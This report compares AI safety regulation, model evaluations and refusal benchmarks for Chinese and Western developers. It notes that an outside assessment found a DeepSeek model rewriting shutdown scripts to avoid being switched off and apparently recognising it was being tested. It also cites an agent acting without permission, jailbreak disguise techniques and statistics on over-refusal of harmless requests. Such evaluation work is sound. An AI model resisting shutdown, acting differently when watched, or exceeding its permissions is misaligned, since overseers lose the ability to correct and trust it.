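China has no general AI law that could make the guidance binding. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that a recent legal revision mentioning AI added no binding obligations for developers. Courts can still act after someone has been harmed. In an opinion issued in autumn 2026, the Supreme People's Court took a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so a victim must show both harm and fault by the provider. According to Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, the official commentary says that developers and providers owe more care, relative to users, as a system becomes more autonomous. Developers therefore have some reason to test their agents, because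 a court might treat a failure to test as fault.

### Open weights and export controls

Chinese officials and scholars have been discussing a rule for the weights themselves. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers, which Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose open technology would file it with a regulator.
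- Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls.
- Core technology with a bearing on national security would in principle stay closed, or open only within strict limits.

Another scholar, Huang Li, instead proposes a list of prohibited releases. It would bar developers from publishing weights that someone could use to work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find weaknesses in computer systems. Huang's list addresses catastrophic misuse far more directly than Chen's tiers, because "strategic" technology may be valuable to the state without being dangerous if misused.

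By August, the tiers had appeared in state media but not in legislation. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that one reason not to hurry is that few people have enough computing power to run the largest models on a scale that could threaten China, and the United States, which does, already has stronger models. That argument applies better to threats against the Chinese state than to a criminal group that needs to run only one copy of a model.

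China's Ministry of Commerce has talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options in July ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. Officials at the meetings also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. Draft export controls followed in the autumn, and on 29 October Concordia AI judged them "not the end of open weight".

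Export controls could delay a dangerous release, but they have a different purpose from a safety evaluation. A ministry that wants to protect Chinese technology from rivals might block the export of a harmless model because it is commercially valuable, or allow the export of a risky one that has little commercial value.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, the think tank behind the 2024 commitments. Through its members it can test models, publish research, contribute to standards and represent China in talks with foreign institutes. It can't block a release, impose a fine or compel a developer to hand over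 an unreleased model. Those powers belong to the CAC and other government bodies.

Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation for early access to models, but its main job is testing catastrophic risks. In China, the regulator that approves chatbots uses a standard that doesn't mention these risks, and the network that knows most about them has no say in registration.

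### What Western law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to putting a safety framework into law. Since August 2025 developers of the largest models on the European market have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, under which they write a safety framework, test the model and send the results to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that neglect their duties under the Act, whether or not they follow the Code. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and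 security, and Meta refused.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new frontier model at release. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. But a company can decide for itself how much risk is acceptable, as long as it publishes its method and follows it. Z.ai's revenue would be too low for the main duties to apply even if it were based in California.

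The US has no comparable federal law. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum that treat AI safety as a matter of national security, as Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, notes. In a voluntary White House accord of 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

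Chinese and Western developers both now face binding rules, so the usual contrast between Chinese law and voluntary action in the West is out of date. China checks public chatbots before launch, mostly for the content of their answers. Europe and California require developers to examine catastrophic risks but let them release models without prior approval.

### Does compliance replace initiative?

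Chinese regulation requires much of what American companies do by choice to control ordinary content. An American company decides for itself how often its chatbot may produce a discriminatory answer, whereas a Chinese company must meet a pass mark, and the regulator runs its own tests. But Chinese law doesn't require a company to find out whether its model helps a novice make a weapon, and Western safety frameworks mainly address this kind of catastrophic misuse.

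Supporters of binding rules can still argue that they give firmer accountability. Rules apply even to companies that would have promised nothing, and companies can't drop them when a rival pulls ahead, as several American developers dropped their pause pledges. Many Chinese experts think their country already has a fairly comprehensive system while the United States lacks even a basic federal one, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* The approval procedure would also be useful in an emergency. Hogue-Spears, in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, argues that Beijing would need to add little to its existing rules to control a model as dangerous as Anthropic's Mythos. That is plausible for a chatbot, because the CAC already has the forms, the officials and the power to refuse, and could add a fourth bank of questions.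 It is less plausible for open weights, unless the state extends registration to them.

The opposing view is that a developer who leaves safety to the regulator is being passive, because the developer sees a new model months before any official does and can test it while there is still time to change the training. A regulator has to know about a danger before it can write a rule. TC260, for example, described models that deceive their testers only after companies and researchers had found such models. Meeting all the requirements of the Chinese standard doesn't show that a company would stop a release over a danger that no rule covers.

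The two views are compatible, since a company can obey a strict rule and also look for dangers beyond it. Some Chinese developers have begun to do so. The registration rules did not require ByteDance to set up its new safety department or Z.ai to delay releasing its weights. DeepSeek's December policy is harder to classify because its four areas of danger are almost exactly the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, and both documents call them "systemic". DeepSeek may have chosen that list on its merits or to prepare to comply with European law.

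## Which safety tests developers run and publish

Chinese law doesn't require tests for catastrophic misuse, so Chinese developers decide whether to run them. By mid-2026 the leading American developers were publishing long reports on such tests, while Mistral and the Chinese developers in the main international comparison had published almost nothing about them. DeepSeek has since paid an outside organisation to run such tests on one of its models, and the results are public.

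### The AI Safety Index

The comparison comes from the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the fourth edition published by the Future of Life Institute. It grades nine companies. Three are Chinese (Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek), but the index leaves out the other four main Chinese developers, Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance and Tencent.

The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered and Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not.

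Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six domains. The panel included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Reviewers graded only the domains in their own field, against fixed standards, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute converted the grades to points (4 for an A, 2 for a C, 0 for an F), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. Each domain therefore counts equally, even though information sharing has ten indicators and safety frameworks has four.

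| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
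| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Small differences in the overall scores mean little because there are so few reviewers that the margin of error must be wide. Outsiders can't calculate it because the Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. This uncertainty is reason to dismiss the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba, but not the larger one between Google DeepMind and Z.ai. DeepSeek and xAI have both dropped from a D to an F since the previous edition, in winter 2025.

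All three Chinese companies failed in existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, but so did Meta, xAI and Mistral. The Chinese and American companies differed more in risk assessment, which covers the tests a company has run on its current flagship model. The three Chinese companies and Mistral failed, while every American company got at least a D-. Missing tests are especially serious for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

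In the current harms domain, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, well ahead of Meta and xAI and only a third of a grade behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The domain mostly covers model behaviour and its consequences. It includes four sets of standard safety tests, privacy, watermarks, military use and the company's record of incidents. Reviewers found Alibaba's test results better than expected and praised the company for disclosing how often its models misbehave.

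Reviewers marked the American companies down for incidents affecting their users. They cited the use of xAI's Grok to make sexual images of real people, including minors, a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over children's safety, and lawsuits over users' deaths that involve OpenAI and Google. Alibaba's main incident was an AI agent that acted without permission, and reviewers thought the company had handled it properly. Some of this difference may arise because American lawsuits put alleged harms on record, whereas researchers who work from public sources might never learn of a similar case in China. If so, the index's scores for Chinese companies are too high in this domain.

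### A system card beside two Chinese reports

The Future of Life Institute also gave its reviewers a summary of what each company had published about its flagship model. The table below uses that summary to compare OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 with what Z.ai published about GLM-5 and what DeepSeek published about V4. All three models date from the first half of 2026.

| Item | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5 | DeepSeek V4 |
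|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge useful for biological weapons | 350 unpublished virology questions; 108 questions on laboratory protocols, with 19 PhD scientists for comparison; other tests | No details | Nothing |
| Biological design | Tasks in designing proteins and DNA sequences | No details | Nothing |
| Cyberattacks | Hacking puzzles; 15 simulated networks; a search for flaws in widely used, well-defended software | One score, given as a measure of ability | Nothing |
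| Version tested | Several pre-release versions, including one trained to refuse less | The released version | Nothing |
| Outside testers | SecureBio, Irregular, and the American and British government institutes | None named | None named |
| Conclusion | "High" in both areas of danger, below "Critical" | None | None |

OpenAI's tests are useful mainly because they give readers something to compare each score with, so readers can judge OpenAI's conclusions for themselves. For one test, experts wrote out 52 laboratory protocols, and OpenAI asked the model and 12 scientists with PhDs three troubleshooting questions about each. An expert at the 80th percentile got 36.4 percent right, so a model that scores higher does better than most of the experts at a skill people usually learn by working in a lab.

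GLM-5's one cyber result is hard to interpret without such a comparison. Z.ai reported that the model scored 43.2 percent on CyberGym, a test of whether AI can find weaknesses in real open-source software. Anthropic ran the same test on Claude Opus 4.7, using 1,507 tasks, and concluded from this and other tests that the model's hacking ability was roughly the same as its predecessor's. Z.ai presented its score as a selling point, and its report doesn't discuss what the score implies about risk, though the company may well have done so internally.

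The Western cards have serious weaknesses too. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 could help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon, and it applied its stronger safeguards without settling the question. The model solved 96 percent of one set of hacking puzzles at the first attempt, so those puzzles can no longer separate capable models from more capable ones. Anthropic based its finding that the model could not yet automate AI research partly on the judgement of the officer responsible for its safety policy, who had talked to staff and watched their work. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety tests, though it described the changes.

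According to the index's reviewers, almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both pay their outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, so any danger to the company's own systems would have arisen before the testers' results were available.

Not all Western developers publish cards like these. xAI reported biology and hacking tests for Grok 4.1 but did not assign the model a risk level. In the Institute's summary, the biology and hacking entries are empty for Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max.

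DeepSeek had published safety tests before V4. Its paper on R1 appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after the model, and included results from tests with standard sets of harmful requests, with jailbreaks and in about 50 languages. DeepSeek concluded that R1 alone was moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that it was safer with an external filter. These tests measured whether the model refused or behaved decently, but not how much it could help someone who had got past the refusals, which is what OpenAI's biology questions are meant to measure.

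### How often Chinese developers publish results

Concordia AI released the 2026 edition of its report on AI safety in China on 14 July. In September, the Bloomberg column *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that, by Concordia AI's count, only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results alongside any release in the past year.

SemiAnalysis counted releases instead of developers and got a much lower figure. According to China Economic Review, its researchers could match a published safety result to 31 (3.6 percent) of the 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only nine models (1.1 percent) had the result available by launch.

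The two counts are compatible. A company that releases 50 models and publishes a safety test for one of them is among Concordia AI's five, but its other 49 models lower the SemiAnalysis percentage. Both methods can mislead. Concordia AI's method gives a company full credit for a single result. SemiAnalysis's total averages about 95 models per company, so it probably includes many early models and small variants that nobody would expect to be tested for help with weapons. The SemiAnalysis figure also covers only Chinese companies, so it doesn't show how much more often Western companies publish safety tests. A count of every small model from Google or Meta might give a low percentage too.

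The figure of nine is the most worrying for safety. When developers publish test results at launch, users and other developers can take precautions from the start. Results that appear months later may still be informative, but by then people have downloaded the weights.

### DeepSeek's outside assessment

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside test of a DeepSeek model, appeared on 26 November 2026, a week before DeepSeek published its risk policy. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek commissioned the work for a fee that was agreed in advance and didn't depend on the outcome. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto them.

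Concordia AI tested the model with and without additional guardrails, and compared it with its April predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also attacked the model's safeguards. In all five areas, the model's dangerous abilities were below those of both the best closed models and the best open ones:

- **Cyberattacks:** the model can help people find and exploit weaknesses in software, but it can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
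- **Biology:** it beats human baselines on some tests and may make it easier to troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences.
- **Chemistry:** it knows a great deal but falls short of the strongest models on hazardous compounds and difficult reasoning.
- **Manipulation:** its attempts at covert manipulation are easier to spot than its predecessor's. It avoids harmful persuasion more often than before, though still less often than the other models.
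- **Loss of control:** it has limited ability to copy or improve itself. Without guardrails, however, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of relevant cases. With them, it did so in 12 percent.

Concordia AI checked the logs from the shutdown test and found that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. It may have behaved differently from how it would in real use, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the figures suggest.

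Under DeepSeek's new policy, these results would put the model in the lowest tier, L1, so DeepSeek could publish the weights after its usual safety assessment. But Concordia AI warns that weaker dangerous abilities don't necessarily mean lower risk in use, since the model breaks safety rules much more often without guardrails. A tier based only on a comparison of abilities would not reflect this risk, so whether DeepSeek catches it depends largely on how thorough the usual assessment is.

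Reviewers of the Future of Life Institute's index criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind for paying their outside testers, and the same objection applies here. Concordia AI also sells advice on AI safety, so it has some interest in good relations with developers. But fixing the fee beforehand and giving up the veto are sensible protections, and a client would be unlikely to want the finding about shutdown scripts. The timing is a bigger weakness. If "0813" stands for 13 August, as the naming suggests, the results came out more than three months after the model. Concordia AI also had only API access, which is more limited than the access OpenAI has when it tests a version of its own model trained to refuse less.

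### Tests by Chinese research institutes

Much of the published evidence about Chinese models' dangerous abilities comes from state-backed institutes. Shanghai AI Lab's July 2025 study placed 18 Chinese and Western models in green, yellow and red zones for seven kinds of risk. Every model stayed in the green zone for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models also reached yellow for copying themselves or for deception.

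Later in 2025, the lab and two partners published PACEbench, a more realistic hacking test described in Concordia AI's newsletter. Many earlier tests gave a model one machine with one known weakness. In PACEbench, the model faces several machines without knowing which it can break into, has to chain attacks together, and meets real defences such as web application firewalls. The seven leading models in the study completed some of the simple tasks, did much worse with several machines, and never got past the defences.

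The researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks. That conclusion was soon out of date. The Future of Life Institute notes that by April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and was writing working attacks without human guidance. Even a well-designed hacking evaluation may need repeating within months.

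CAICT, the think tank of China's industry ministry, tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai and published the results in November 2025. It had the models write programs from descriptions, rewrite existing programs and explain what programs do. CAICT checked for ordinary faults, such as code that doesn't work, and for whether the models would help with attacks.

According to Concordia AI, CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Text-to-code was the most dangerous kind of task. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could have caused real harm without changes. When testers used more advanced prompts to get round the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time. In code-to-code tasks, they resisted 53.7 percent of malicious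 requests.

A body close to the government published these unflattering results for three of China's best-known developers, which counts against the idea that Chinese institutions simply hide bad news about Chinese models. But CAICT tested models that were already public, so the results could not have influenced their release. CAICT also left chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks out of the accompanying report, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had stressed them before.

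CAICT says that Chinese and foreign tests use similar methods, but that foreign tests concentrate more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on whether a model complies with Chinese law, policy and values. CAICT's own safety benchmark had covered topics such as whether models seek power, but its May 2025 update reported only on hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. All 15 models in the results hallucinated more than 10 percent of the time. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the authorities had begun to build another state-led benchmark, which addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucination.

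Even so, official interest in frontier risks is growing. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs a group whose vice-chairs come from state bodies including CAICT and a police research institute. At its first meeting, on 31 March, he called for work on frontier risks before they arrive and for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results, the newsletter AI Safety in China reports. CAICT has also invited companies to register models for a 2026 round of tests, after which it will issue certificates and publicise results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Companies that expect poor results may not register.

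### Whether the comparison is fair

The Chinese industry insiders who objected to being judged by Western standards cited China's own cultural context. The companies had already lost business because of Western doubts. More than ten countries had banned or restricted DeepSeek, according to tech360.tv's *Chinese AI Companies Defend Their Safety Practices Amid Western Criticism*.

The argument from culture is reasonable for some kinds of content but much weaker for weapons and hacking. Chinese and American users may disagree about what insults a religion or a national hero, so a test written in California could easily mark a sensible Chinese answer as wrong. But a nerve agent works the same way in both countries, and China's own Governance Framework lists many of the dangers that Western developers test for.

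A better objection is that companies score higher on such indexes if they publish a lot, in English, through institutions that are common in the West. Some of the Future of Life Institute's indicators do favour Western companies. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. The indicators for voluntary cooperation include the EU's Code of Practice, the Institute's own survey, and a reporting scheme of the G7, which China doesn't belong to. None of these cooperation indicators specifically covers the commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024, although reviewers gave companies a little credit for signing such texts.

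The Institute tries to correct for this by briefing its reviewers on Chinese law in each domain. The briefing explains that a "recommended" standard may be compulsory in practice, and that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because the state expects different things of them. It was little help on risk assessment, however, because it said that no binding national rule or national standard explicitly addressed frontier risks. A draft Shanghai standard listed deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons among the dangerous abilities of large models, but limited the required testing to cyberattacks.

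If we count only risk assessment and current harms, the two domains closest to actual tests and outcomes, and convert the published letter grades back into points, the companies' order hardly changes. Anthropic averages 2.5, OpenAI and Google DeepMind 2.15, Meta 1.0, Z.ai and Alibaba 0.85, xAI and DeepSeek 0.35, and Mistral zero. These figures are approximate because the letters are rounded. Institutional indicators such as whistleblower policies and G7 forms therefore don't explain why the Chinese companies trail the top three. Answering the survey doesn't seem to have made much difference either, since Z.ai answered it, Alibaba didn't, and they finished 0.01 apart.

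Language and Western habits can't be the whole explanation either, because the French company came last and the American company xAI ranked below two of the three Chinese companies.

Poor disclosure is harder to rule out as an explanation for the low scores, because a company that tests in private gets the same F in risk assessment as one that doesn't test. Z.ai and Alibaba trail OpenAI by 1.4 points overall but by only 0.3 in current harms, where reviewers could look at how the models performed and what had happened to users. Most of their deficit therefore concerns what the companies do and what they publish, which the index doesn't measure separately. The disclosure explanation is weaker for DeepSeek, which also did badly in current harms.

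The Institute gives Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek the same three recommendations, word for word, while each Western company gets its own. This suggests that the reviewers knew less about the Chinese companies, although the three may have the same faults. If the reviewers lacked information, the companies could correct that by publishing more.

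## What models refuse, and why

Anyone with access to a model can send it a list of questions and count how many it declines, so refusal tests also cover companies that publish little about safety. But the result depends heavily on the questions. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sent 15 clearly dangerous biology requests to 19 models. Anthropic's Claude models declined all of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 declined about 1 percent. In another test a few months later, the ranking of the two companies reversed. A newer Claude declined only half of the requests it should have declined, and two newer DeepSeek models declined about 95 percent or more.

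Refusals also fall into three kinds. The first is refusing a harmful request, which is the purpose of safety training. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a prompt that asks for reasons why pregnant women should let their partners make decisions for them. Meta's Llama-3-8B declined, while a small DeepSeek model listed the supposed benefits. The second is over-refusal, which is refusing a harmless request. For example, the same Llama model declined to help someone set up a website for debate and free speech. The third is political refusal, which is declining a question because a government considers the subject sensitive. An example is declining to answer "What happened at Tiananmen Square?", even though a truthful answer would not give anyone the means to hurt others.

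Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (-0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. Llama-3-8B refused 11 percent of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.3 percent of harmful ones, while the small DeepSeek model refused 0.3 percent and gave unsafe answers to 30 percent. Both rates were under 1 percent for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, and they were 41 and 12 percent for the Indian model Airavata. These models are small and fairly old, and the study's two automated judges often gave conflicting ratings of which answers were harmful. Still, the rate of unsafe answers differed far more between the two Chinese models than between Qwen and Llama.

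### The Chinese lead in ELBench

Chinese models have a very large lead on *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026), a test of AI for schools. It gave nine models 1,000 safety questions, including 250 requests that a model should refuse, 250 harmful requests that a good teacher would steer somewhere constructive, 250 harmless questions that sound sensitive, and 100 jailbreaks. The table shows the percentage that each general-purpose model handled correctly.

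| Model | Requests to refuse | Requests to redirect | Harmless questions | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97.0 | 99.3 | 100 | 67.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.7 | 97.3 | 100 | 43.0 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 61.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.4 | 98.0 | 100 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.0 | 83.9 | 100 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

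Jiang and colleagues summarise the first column as 94.7 to 99.7 percent for Chinese models and 39.5 to 50.4 percent for American ones. The Chinese range excludes ByteDance's Doubao, and the 99.7 percent is for Safe-InnoSpark, a model trained specially for safe use in schools.

The requests that models are expected to refuse fall into two groups. The first covers what the researchers call universal harms, such as breaches of privacy, illegal activity and dangerous instructions. The second covers content that violates a particular region's norms, in this case China's norms on state governance, "core values", and ethnic and religious matters. An American model that answers a question from the second group counts as failing, although many users outside China would want it to answer.

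The Chinese lead was 28.9 percentage points larger on the regional questions than on the universal ones, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 18.8 to 38.5. The lead on dangers that everyone recognises is therefore smaller than in the headline figures, but the Chinese models are still ahead.

Declining is only one safe way to respond, so that remaining lead doesn't mean the American models gave harmful answers. GPT-5.4 steered the student towards something constructive on every request in the second column, and it may have done the same for some in the first.

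The jailbreak results look quite different from the refusal rates on plain requests. GPT-5.4 and Doubao resisted all the jailbreaks, yet each had the lowest refusal rate among its country's general-purpose models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused nearly every plain request but resisted fewer than half of the jailbreaks. Gemini did poorly on both, so the jailbreak results don't divide cleanly by country either. With only 100 jailbreak prompts, small differences in this column mean little, but a gap between 43 and 100 percent is too wide to be chance.

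Models that scored higher on safety in ELBench tended to score lower on practical teaching (a correlation of -0.83 across the nine models). Jiang and colleagues suspect that training a model to refuse makes it less open in ways that hurt its teaching. If so, the models didn't show this by over-refusing. Every model answered nearly all the harmless questions, though those questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

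Good questions for testing over-refusal are hard to write in Chinese, according to *CSSBench* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026). In English, "killing a child process", which means stopping a program that another program started, makes a useful test because it sounds violent, but the Chinese translation can read as purely technical. Zhou and colleagues therefore prepared 250 borderline questions that sound natural in Chinese and tried them on ten small Chinese models. Several of the models that had seemed safe also refused many of these questions.

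### Differences among Chinese models

A benchmark from September 2026 avoids some of these problems by judging the answers themselves. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues listed 269 risks and wrote two Chinese prompts about each, one phrased as a question and one as a statement. They disguised these 538 prompts in 21 ways, such as role play, translation and code, which produced another 8,877. Four Chinese models answered all the prompts without outside filters. The table gives percentages.

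| Model | Refusal rate | Unsafe answers, all prompts | Unsafe answers, plain prompts | Unsafe answers, disguised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53.1 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 11.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 51.3 | 12.9 | 1.1 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11.9 | 23.6 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 31.7 | 28.4 | 1.9 | 30.1 |

Kimi refused more than twice as often as DeepSeek but still gave more unsafe answers. DeepSeek answered safely about three quarters of the time and refused only an eighth of the time, so most of its safe answers were not refusals. Kimi's unsafe answers were also more useful to someone with bad intentions. Yang and colleagues rated 19 percent of Kimi's answers as both unsafe and of real practical help, compared with 4 percent of Qwen's.

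All four models responded safely to at least 96 percent of plain prompts, and nearly all of the difference between them appeared when the researchers disguised the request. The most effective disguise hid a short phrase in the first characters of separate pieces of text, and the models responded unsafely to an average of 91 percent of those prompts.

All four companies are Chinese and work under the same national rules, yet Kimi's rate of unsafe answers was two and a half times Qwen's. The gap must come from something that differs between the companies. A forecast based only on a developer's country would have missed it, because all four would have received the same score.

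The researchers defined "unsafe" broadly, using an internal policy that they have not published. Under that policy, translating a harmful statement counts as harmful in itself. One model translated a French sentence that called smoking one of life's pleasures, and the answer counted as unsafe because it had no health warning. Several of the researchers work for iFLYTEK, a Chinese company whose own language models were not in the study. The study didn't include any Western models either, so it can't show whether 11 or 28 percent is high by international standards.

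Yang and colleagues also ran seven automated safety judges, which are models that classify answers as safe or unsafe, on the answers to the disguised prompts. The most sensitive judge found 64 percent of the unsafe answers and the least sensitive found 23 percent. Other benchmarks that rely on a single such judge could easily make a model look much safer than it is.

### Telling political refusals from safety refusals

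Chinese law gives developers a reason to train models to avoid some political subjects, but American models also decline some political questions, so a refusal on a political subject isn't necessarily censorship. Researchers try to distinguish political refusals from safety refusals by keeping the topic the same and changing how harmful the request looks. When the request is harmless, a model that was refusing for safety reasons should answer it, while one that avoids the topic should still refuse.

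*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) varies the tone of its prompts. It uses 32 prompts in English, four on each of eight subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, ranging from neutral to provocative. Each has a matching prompt about a comparable subject outside China. Tiananmen is paired with Kent State, the Ohio university where National Guardsmen shot students in 1970, and Xinjiang with the internment of Japanese Americans. If a model refuses the prompt about China but answers the matching one, a general reluctance to discuss state violence can't explain the refusal.

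Frank found that the Chinese models that refused to answer a question about Tiananmen did so even when it was worded neutrally. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused only the harsher wordings, such as those calling Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator.

Frank then ran the prompts and their twins on 46 models, and 38 gave usable results. Baidu's ERNIE and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B censored the Chinese subjects 74 percentage points more often than the twins. The next largest gap was 38 points, for Amazon's Nova, an American model. Frank suggests that Nova's gap may come from its training data. A model from the Chinese company Meituan had a gap of 21 points, and DeepSeek v3.1, a Tencent model and two non-Chinese models had gaps between 10 and 20 points. Another 29 models had gaps within 10 points of zero, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 and the tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral.

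An earlier round with only eight prompts put Kimi K2's gap at 88 points, but with 32 prompts it fell to 9. Samples this small can be badly misleading, and many claims about censorship in particular models rest on a handful of striking examples.

The language of a prompt also affects whether models refuse it. Frank gave a smaller set of models 16 Chinese prompts, all from the two harshest levels. Zhipu's GLM-Z1, GLM-4 and Phi-4-mini refused none of the 32 English prompts but three of the Chinese ones. A small DeepSeek model refused none in English and two in Chinese. Tone can't explain these differences, because the models had answered even the harshest English prompts. Qwen3-8B refused four prompts in each language, which is a higher rate in Chinese, but tone might explain that difference because the four English prompts it refused could all have been harsh.

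A model can also censor without refusing. Human reviewers found party propaganda in 94 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese answers and 78 percent of the small DeepSeek model's. They found no propaganda in GLM-4's answers and rated 88 percent of them accurate, so Chinese developers differ here too. In the Qwen family, refusals of the Chinese prompts rose from 6 percent in a 2024 model to 25 percent in a 2025 one, then fell to zero in two small models from February 2026. Over the same period, Frank's score for slanted answers rose from 4.3 to the maximum of 5.

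An auditor who counted only refusals would conclude that Alibaba had stopped censoring these models. The Chinese registration standard may have encouraged the change, since it limits how often a chatbot may refuse a set of questions that includes politics and history. Google's Gemini assigned the slant scores, and it tends to flag bias where people don't. In a separate check, it labelled 43 answers as politically evasive, and a human reviewer agreed about only 14. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than the perfect score.

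*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models would still refuse a topic once the provocative content was removed. Half of its 3,600 prompts are based on tweets that the platform had removed or governments had asked it to withhold, in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia. The other half take subjects that are sensitive in China and transfer them to six countries, including the United States and France. The researchers first recorded how often the models refused these prompts. They then reduced each prompt to its topic and asked only whether the model could answer questions about it. They counted a refusal at this stage as censorship, because the question contains nothing harmful.

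Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused 63 percent of the original prompts, the highest rate of any model. Qwen 2.5 refused 39 percent, OpenAI's GPT-4o 37 percent and a DeepSeek R1 model 26 percent. Llama 3.1 8B also had the highest refusal rate on the bare questions, 27 percent, but the researchers excluded the 87 percent of its replies that were irrelevant or nonsensical. That rate is weak evidence of censorship because it is based on only roughly an eighth of the model's replies.

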